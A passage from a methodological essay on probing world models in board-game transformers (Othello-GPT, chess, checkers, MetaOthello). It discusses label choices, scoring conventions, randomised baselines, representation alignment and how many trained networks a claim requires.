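Passes might also explain why Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. They suggest that the network may not need the whole board by then, or may struggle to compute it. But wrong labels after passes would produce the same decline even if the network computed every board correctly.

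An easy way to get correct labels and count the passes is to replay the games with a program that implements the rules and records the real player to move after each move. Positions after a pass are also worth scoring separately against two sets of labels, one based on the real player to move and the other on whether the move number is odd or even. The network has accounted for the pass if the probe's predictions match the real player to move, and is only counting moves if they match the odd-even labels.

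Baldwin also trained a linear probe to predict who moves next, and it was more than 99% accurate. Where passes are rare, counting moves could be about as accurate, so this result needs the same separate test. His vocabulary includes a token for passing, and if the game records contained it at every pass, the length of the sequence would always give the right player. But he remarks that one colour can place two pieces in a row, which suggests that the records did not contain the token at every pass.

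### Which moves and squares go into the average

Even with correct labels, the choice of moves can change a probe's score by 30 points. For example, a probe that always recognises empty squares but guesses the colour of every disc scores higher early in the game, when more squares are empty.

| Moves included | Empty squares | Score of this probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| 21–40 | 46.1% | 73.0% |
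| 41–59 | 15.6% | 57.8% |

The probe decodes no information about colour in any of the three ranges. Leaving out the last third of the game, perhaps to avoid passes, raises the probe's average score, and leaving out the opening lowers it, but neither changes what the probe can decode.

Scoring only the filled squares removes this effect, since the probe then gets 50% in every range. For published results the conversion is easy if the probe makes no mistakes on empty squares. This is roughly true for Othello-GPT, where Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from filled 98.9% of the time after the first attention step. Subtracting the 46.9% of squares that are empty and dividing by the 53.1% that are filled gives:

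| Probe | All squares | Filled squares only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, absolute | 75.0% | 52.9% |
| Nonlinear, absolute | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Linear, relative | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The linear probe with absolute labels is barely better than chance on the filled squares, and this comparison describes its performance much more clearly than a score of 75%.

Accuracy is especially misleading when one label is very common, as it was for Nanda and colleagues' probes for flipped discs. If a move flips two discs, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right for 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%. Nanda and colleagues therefore reported F1, which is zero for such a probe, and their probes scored 97.1.

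Average accuracy over squares also does not show how often the whole board is right. When *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reported that a probe classified 99.2% of chess squares correctly, a reader pointed out that this is consistent with only 50% of positions being fully correct. An error rate of 0.8% is an average of 0.51 wrong squares per board. If no board has more than one error, 49% of boards are fully correct. If errors are independent, the share is 0.992⁶⁴, or about 60%, and it is higher still if they cluster on a few difficult boards. A claim that a network tracks the position should also be supported by the share of fully correct boards, because one misplaced piece can change which moves are legal.

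### Which character to read in chess

Othello-GPT receives one token per move, so each move has one obvious vector to probe. Karvonen's chess networks receive games one character at a time, in text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and each move spans several characters. His public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, gives every character a board label and changes the label only at a space.

| Text read so far | Board label | State of the text |
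|---|---|---|
| "1." | Starting position | White is about to move |
| "1.e" | Starting position | White's move is half written |
| "1.e4" | Starting position | White's move is complete |
| "1.e4" and a space | Position after e4 | Black is about to move |

In the third row, the label is one move behind the text. A probe that read the updated board from the "4" would be marked wrong on e2 and e4 and score 96.9%, which is high enough for the labelling mistake to go unnoticed. Karvonen's default settings avoid this by probing at the full stop before each of White's moves and the space before each of Black's, where the label matches everything written so far.

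The code also has an option to use the character after each of these, which is the first character of the next move. The board label is still correct there, but the input now includes a clue about which piece will move, such as an "N" for a knight. This clue would help a probe for the next move, and even a probe for the board may be reading activations that the network has begun to prepare for a different prediction.

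Because the two players' turns fall on different characters, Karvonen trained one group of 64 probes for White's turns and another for Black's. This avoids the problem with products, but for the reason given above, the probes' accuracy does not show whether the network stores ownership or colour. Applying the probes for White's turns to Black's turns, with the piece colours swapped, would test this directly.

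The code also filters and trims the games before probing. It discards games shorter than 365 characters and cuts the rest to that length, although comments elsewhere in the code mention 680. At about 11 characters per turn, 365 characters cover roughly 33 turns. The code then drops the games with the fewest moves and takes only as many positions from each remaining game as the shortest one has. As a result, the test excludes quick wins and long endgames.

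Opening positions are all included, and they are easy to predict. Before White's third move, the players have made four moves and changed at most eight squares, so repeating the starting position is right for at least 56 of 64 squares, or 87.5%. Reporting accuracy by turn would separate these positions from the middle of the game, where many captures have changed the board.

### Discovery or a search for a good score?

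Researchers disagree about how to judge the change of labels in Othello. Some say that trying labels until a probe works is how researchers discover what a network represents. Others say that each set of labels is a hypothesis, so a researcher who tries several must report them all and test the best one on fresh data.

Nanda and colleagues argue for discovering what a network represents and warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto it. They imagine a perfect model of the physical world with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who probes for distance would call the representation nonlinear, but Newton's law of gravitation uses the squared distance, which the neuron represents linearly. In such a case, more care with the original labels cannot correct the conclusion. Li and colleagues had a randomised network and several layers to compare,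 but neither comparison could have shown that black and white were the wrong categories.

Two further results support the view that the probe discovered structure in the network rather than benefiting from easier labels. Switching from absolute to relative labels made the linear probe far more accurate but barely improved predictions from Garg's features without flips. Adding the relative probe's vectors to the activations also changed the network's moves as predicted.

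The opposing view is based on the number of choices a researcher has. Two sets of labels, three possible characters, games with or without the opening, and scores over all squares or only the filled ones make 24 combinations, or 192 with eight layers. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell how many others the researcher tried. As with the choice of layer, splitting the data by game does not help if the researcher chose the labels by their test scores.

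Choosing labels for high scores also tends to mean choosing easy ones. In Othello, the simplest way to get a nearly perfect score is to probe only for whether each square is empty. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided this label because it is a linear function of the list of moves, so probing for it would reveal little about the network. Any new set of labels therefore needs its own baselines, including a new randomised network result and a new floor.

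Researchers may be able to put off choosing labels by learning features without them. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and found features related to disc colour and stability. It describes these features as more robust than those linear probes find. Researchers still have to decide what each feature represents, usually by comparing it with labels.

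For relative labels, later work has met most of the stricter view's requirements. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* applied the idea from Othello to newly trained chess networks, where "it basically worked on my first try". Baldwin trained his own Othello network on 5 million new games, and his linear probes exceeded 97% in layers 5 to 8. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also set out to compare the two sets of labels on a separately trained network. In each case the researchers had chosen which labels to test before they had the new network, so the original search cannot explain the result.

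The stricter view matters more when a change of labels adds only two or three points. The remedy is easy to apply when a program can simulate the game. The researcher lists the labels, positions and scoring rules in advance, chooses among them using one set of games, then generates a new set and tests the choice once. Publishing the scores of the rejected labels lets readers see how large the search was.

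A negative result covers only the labels that someone tried. Li and colleagues claimed more than their measurements support, but the measurements still support the narrower claim that, across both players' turns, a linear probe cannot reliably read whether a disc is black or white.

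## How many models, games and datasets a claim needs

Much of the evidence about Othello comes from one network, which Li and colleagues trained on synthetic games and published. Nanda and colleagues probed the same network, as did Garg. Their results confirm each other's measurements, but they can't show that another network would have learned the same thing.

One network is enough to show that a transformer trained only on moves can represent the board. Researchers need several networks to show that such transformers usually do, and they need to test other games and architectures to make claims about board games or language models in general.

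| Repetition | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New probe seeds | Whether the score depends on how the probe happened to train | Whether another network would score the same |
| Newly trained copies | Whether the finding depends on the network's starting weights | Whether it depends on the architecture or the data |
| Other architectures | Whether the finding needs this kind of network | Whether it needs this game |
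| Other data or games | Whether the finding needs these games or these rules | Whether a flaw common to all the experiments produced it |

### Probe seeds and training seeds

Li and colleagues trained their probes with 100 random seeds and found that the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. They don't report retraining the Othello networks, so this result doesn't show how much two networks trained in the same way would differ.

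Extra probes cannot make up for missing networks. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of a between networks and b between probes on the same network. With N networks and R probes on each, the standard error of the average score is

√(a²/N + b²/(N × R))

In this example, the standard deviation is b = 0.1 points between probes on the same network, as in Othello, and a = 1 point between networks, which is an invented value. One network with 100 probes then gives a standard error of 1.00 points, while five networks with one probe each give 0.45 points.

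Networks trained on the same task can differ a great deal internally. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes two networks that learned the same input-output mapping but organised it differently, because both started from large random weights. Networks that started from small weights ended up organised alike. How similar two networks appear also depends on the measure used. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed CKA, which computes how similar the activations for each pair of inputs are within each network, then compares these similarities between networks. CKA matched up the layers of networks trained from different starting weights, where other measures did not.

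For Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, describes training a separate eight-layer network on random games. With relative labels, the linear probes scored 90.8% after the first layer and 99.5% after the last. All eight scores are within 0.1 points of those that Nanda and colleagues published, if "stage 0" in Nanda's results is read as the first layer. This supports the earlier suspicion that Nanda's column is one layer ahead. The close agreement also suggests that training runs barely differ, provided that the two teams probed different networks. That isn't certain, because Hazineh and colleagues also thank Nanda and Li for publishing their networks.

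A simple rule shows how far a few copies go. If n newly trained copies all show a finding, then with 95% confidence the share of copies that would not show it is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 95% for one network, 63% for three and 26% for ten.

### Seven language models on two datasets

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models with a much wider range of architectures to predict Othello moves. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have only a decoder, like Othello-GPT, while Bart, T5 and Flan-T5 also have a separate encoder that reads the input first. The largest have about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model once from weights pretrained on text and once without pretraining, using subsets of the championship and synthetic games. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were illegal, from the best of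 the seven models to the worst.

| Training games | Championship, not pretrained | Championship, pretrained | Synthetic, not pretrained | Synthetic, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 16.8–54.0 | 35.6–73.6 | 33.8–77.2 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 4.8–19.7 | 23.7–37.8 | 25.4–41.5 |
| 200,000 | – | – | 13.6–21.2 | 18.2–45.0 |
| 2 million | – | – | 7.7–16.3 | 7.6–16.6 |
| All | 3.6–5.7 | 3.3–13.7 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |

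When trained on all the synthetic games, nearly all of every model's predictions were legal, so legal play does not depend on one architecture. Pretraining on text often hurt performance. With 20,000 synthetic games, six of the seven models did worse when they started from pretrained weights.

Yuan and Søgaard give one figure for each combination, with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether an odd result comes from a bad training run. For example, the pretrained Flan-T5's error rate rose from 25.4% with 20,000 synthetic games to 45.0% with 200,000, then fell to 8.7% with 2 million. Ten times as much data should not make a model that much worse, so a bad run is a likely cause, but only repeated runs could confirm it.

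In a harder test, the models had to produce two moves in a row. Even after training on all the synthetic games, they failed 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as difficulty with planning ahead, but playing legally takes no planning. After a legal first move, the models face another position of the kind they handle almost perfectly, so they should fail on only about 0.2% of the two-move sequences. The gap may come from how the models generated the second move.

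### Aligning networks instead of probing for the board

To study the models' activations, Yuan and Søgaard did not train probes to read the board. They aligned pairs of models, which means finding a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into the other's, F₂, as closely as possible:

W* = argmin ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

They used Procrustes alignment, which in its standard form allows only rotations and reflections. Suppose that one network represents three positions as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and another represents them as (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The two vectors for each position are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Rotating the first set by 90 degrees counterclockwise makes it match the second, and the similarity becomes 1.

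The two networks therefore arrange the positions in the same way, but the calculation never used the contents of a board. The score would have been the same if both networks recorded only the latest move or the move number. Measuring alignment doesn't require choosing labels, as probing does, but a high score isn't enough to identify what the networks have in common.

In the supervised version, Yuan and Søgaard paired the last-layer activations of two models at the same move of the same game, using 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, they did not give the method these pairs. Instead, they trained a second network to classify which model each vector came from, trained W to make that network misclassify the vectors, and refined the result with further Procrustes steps. The table gives the average cosine similarities, in percent.

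| Models | Championship, supervised | Synthetic, supervised | Championship, unsupervised | Synthetic, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 81.4 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| Bart and T5 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| Bart and Mistral | 88.0 | 79.1 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 80.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
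| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

Yuan and Søgaard call their results considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. They claim up to 99% accuracy in "*unsupervised* grounding" in their abstract, but the highest value in the table is a similarity of 97.2%, not an accuracy.

According to a footnote, these are different models from the ones that played almost perfectly. They were trained on only 20,000 games without pretraining, and 15–18% of their predictions on championship games and 27–38% on synthetic games were illegal. Despite this difference in skill, the supervised similarities average about 82% on both datasets. If alignment measured how well the models had learned the rules, the weaker networks should align less well.

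The unsupervised scores are also puzzling because they are higher than the supervised scores in 5 of the 14 comparisons, by as much as 18 points, although knowing the correct pairs should help. The unsupervised method rebuilds its list of pairs from the closest matches as it goes. If the final score uses those matches instead of the true pairs, it could be high even when the map connects the wrong positions.

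### What two untrained networks would score

Yuan and Søgaard did not align any randomised networks, so they can't separate the similarity that training produced from the similarity any two networks would show when given the same moves. That baseline similarity can be large. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks after adding large random noise to all their weights. CKA gave them a similarity of 0.99, while a trained network and a copy with further training scored 0.95. When Cui and colleagues removed the part of the similarity that the raw images could predict, the values fell to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected.

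The same problem affects both CKA and the measure that Yuan and Søgaard used, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a similar result with a third measure, on which two random networks scored higher than two networks trained for the same task.

Cosine similarity can also be high because of a constant. Suppose that each activation vector is the sum of a part that never changes and a part one third as long that depends on the position, at right angles to it. A rotation that lines up only the constant parts of two networks gives

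3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

even if the other parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the average vector first would prevent this, but Yuan and Søgaard do not mention doing so.

One of their results is evidence against shared input being the whole explanation. Input similarity should matter most in early layers, but when they compared GPT-2 and Flan-T5 layer by layer, the similarity was highest near the end. However, the last layers of both networks have to produce the same kind of output, a score for each possible move. The networks could converge there because they predict similar moves, even if they represent the board differently.

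*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes the missing control, a comparison of untrained networks, for image models. Untrained networks shared dimensions with each other far above chance, but these dimensions differed strongly from those that trained networks learned. An Othello study might find the same, which would mean that much of the similarity in the table is due to learning.

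### How much of the board one layer can compute

Hazineh and colleagues also trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes with relative labels worked even on one-layer networks, with accuracy similar to probes on the first layer of deeper networks.

This success suggests that much of the label can be predicted with little computation. Garg's classifier, which used features that ignore flips, reached about 81% with relative labels. The figures below show how much of the gap between that 81% and 100% the eight-layer network's scores close. They are approximate because the two studies used different test positions.

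| Layer | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom above 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 52% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 73% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 85% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 97% |

One layer recovers about half of the improvement that comes from accounting for flips. With only one attention step, it can't replay a game move by move, because each flip depends on earlier ones. But it could learn which discs have probably changed colour from who has played nearby. A score of 91% is therefore weak evidence that a network follows the rules. The rise from 91% to 99.5% is stronger evidence, because it requires several more layers.

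To test whether the networks used the board, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible next moves and edited the activations after one so that the probe's output matched the board that would follow the other. In the eight-layer network, the predictions changed to match the new board mainly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one head behaved similarly. The one-layer network did not respond to the edit, and Hazineh and colleagues conclude that it does not use the board to choose moves. But this test was unlikely to detect such use in a one-layer network, because no layers remain after the edit to use the new board.

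### Human games and random games

Li and colleagues trained separate networks on championship and synthetic games, so the two datasets can be compared directly. The table gives the error rate on the championship network minus the error rate on the synthetic one, in percentage points.

| Probe | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
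| Nonlinear | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 7.8 |

The gap widens until layer 7 with a nonlinear probe. The linear probe shows little of this, probably because it used absolute labels. A researcher who used only the linear probe would have concluded that the choice of dataset hardly matters.

The synthetic dataset differs in style from the championship one, but it is also far larger. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that size is the main reason for the gap. With 20,000 games of each kind, all 14 of their networks made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on synthetic ones, so human games are no harder to learn from, at least when the test games are also human. Legal-move results alone don't show the effect on probes, but training a network on about 112,000 random games, the size of the championship training set, and probing it would settle the question.

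The style of play in the training games probably also affects what the network uses. Li and colleagues changed each square in the network's representation of the board, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In their examples, the network trained on synthetic games depended only on the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

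### Checkers

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) moved the experiment to checkers in *CheckersGPT*. They trained transformers with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers to predict the next character in the text of 22,607 human games, and another eight-layer transformer on 16 million random games. They used linear probes with relative labels to read the 32 playable squares, and ran the same probes on randomised networks of each size.

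| Network | Best layer, trained | Best layer, randomised | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, random games | 87.2% | 75.7% | 11.5 |
| 8 layers, human games | 86.6% | 75.7% | 10.9 |
| 4 layers, human games | 80.0% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| 2 layers, human games | 79.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 |
| 1 layer, human games | 72.6% | 76.1% | −3.5 |

These margins are far smaller than in Othello or in Karvonen's chess networks. The one-layer network scored below its randomised version, although one layer was enough for a good score in Othello. The text format may be part of the reason. A checkers move such as "11-15" takes five characters instead of a single token, so a network has to combine the digits into squares before it can work out what moved, which is difficult in one layer.

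The eight-layer network trained on random games had the best probe score but could hardly play. By the end of training, it produced only around 100 legal moves in 100 generated games, while the one trained on human games produced 4,808. The count for each game stops at the first invalid character, so one early error can greatly lower it. Still, the result shows that a network can have a good probe score and play poorly. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they could not test whether either network used the board.

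### Several sets of rules in one network

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato) kept the architecture of Othello-GPT and changed the rules of the game. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. In DelFlank, flanked discs leave the board, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. Some networks were trained on 20 million random games of one version, and others on 20 million games from each of two versions.

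Linear probes with relative labels could decode the board in every game. Chawla and colleagues then compared the probe weights for ordinary Othello with those for another game in the same mixed network. For NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 without alignment. Procrustes alignment raised it from about 0.67 to over 0.90 for DelFlank, and from 0.03 to 0.98 for Iago.

They also aligned shuffled probe weights, which reached 0.68. A rotation can bring unrelated vectors close together when there are few of them relative to the number of dimensions, and here there were 192 vectors in 512 dimensions. The 0.98 for Iago should therefore be compared with 0.68 rather than zero. Yuan and Søgaard aligned many more vectors, which reduces this effect, but they don't report a shuffled baseline.

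Chawla and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. In a mixed network, edits made with one game's probe could change the predicted moves in the other game nearly as well as edits made with that game's own probe. For Iago, they rotated the activations for ordinary Othello at a single layer. At any layer but the last, this made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. These results are much stronger evidence of a shared representation than a high cosine similarity.

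The DelFlank results show how much the choice of test positions can matter. The DelFlank probes were highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, but on move sequences that are also legal in Othello, the layer-5 probe scored only about 67%, while the Othello probe scored about 99%. Such sequences almost never occur in random DelFlank games. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 games out of the 20 million in the training set were still legal under both sets of rules at move 10. The network apparently processed these sequences as Othello, and its representation of the DelFlank board became less accurate.

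Chawla and colleagues trained each network once, all with the same random seed, because they had limited computing power. They acknowledge this, and also that they used a single architecture and only equal mixtures of two games. Their study covers several sets of rules, but it does not show whether a second mixed network would share its board representation in the same way.

### When breadth helps and when it repeats a flaw

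One argument for testing many networks is that any single network might be unusual. In their chess study, Balogh and Jelasity attacked 24 networks, and at least one attack succeeded almost every time against most of them, so one badly trained network cannot explain their result.

The opposing argument is that more networks do not repair a bad test. Suppose that a network without any representation of the board would still pass a test 30% of the time. If chance decides each result separately, the probability that seven such networks all pass is

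0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

But if a flaw in the design, such as similarity caused by the shared input, decides whether they pass, all seven pass or fail together. The probability that all seven pass is then still 0.3, so seven results are no stronger evidence than one.

This second argument is the stronger one for Yuan and Søgaard's alignment, while the first applies to their results on legal moves. Others can miss this distinction when they cite the work. *MetaOthello*, for example, cites it as evidence that the earlier findings about the board replicate across architectures, although Yuan and Søgaard trained no board probes on their seven models.

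Testing more networks can also expose a flaw if some of them ought to fail. In the checkers study, the one-layer network played badly and had a low probe score, as expected. The random-game network also played badly but had a high score, which raises a question that testing another well-trained network would not have raised: whether the probe score reflects playing ability.

### The cheapest repetition for each doubt

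| Doubt | Cheapest useful repetition | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
| The probe happened to train well | New probe seeds and new splits by game | Probes |
| Any network would give this score on this input | Several randomised networks | Probes |
| The network had unusual starting weights | A few new copies of a small network | Networks and probes |
| Only this architecture learns the board | One network with a very different architecture | One network and its probes |
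| The style of play matters, not the number of games | Equal numbers of human and random games | Two networks and their probes |
| The finding holds only under Othello's rules | The published MetaOthello networks | At most the probes |

Training new copies of a model takes the most compute, but the copies need not be full-sized. Hazineh and colleagues' network with four layers and one head responded to edits much like their network with eight layers and eight heads, so a researcher could train several small copies and check whether their results agree before training a large one.

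The most useful addition to the alignment of the seven language models is a control with random weights. A researcher could give each model random weights, run it on the same 1,000 games and align the same pairs again. This takes little compute because none of the models has to be trained.
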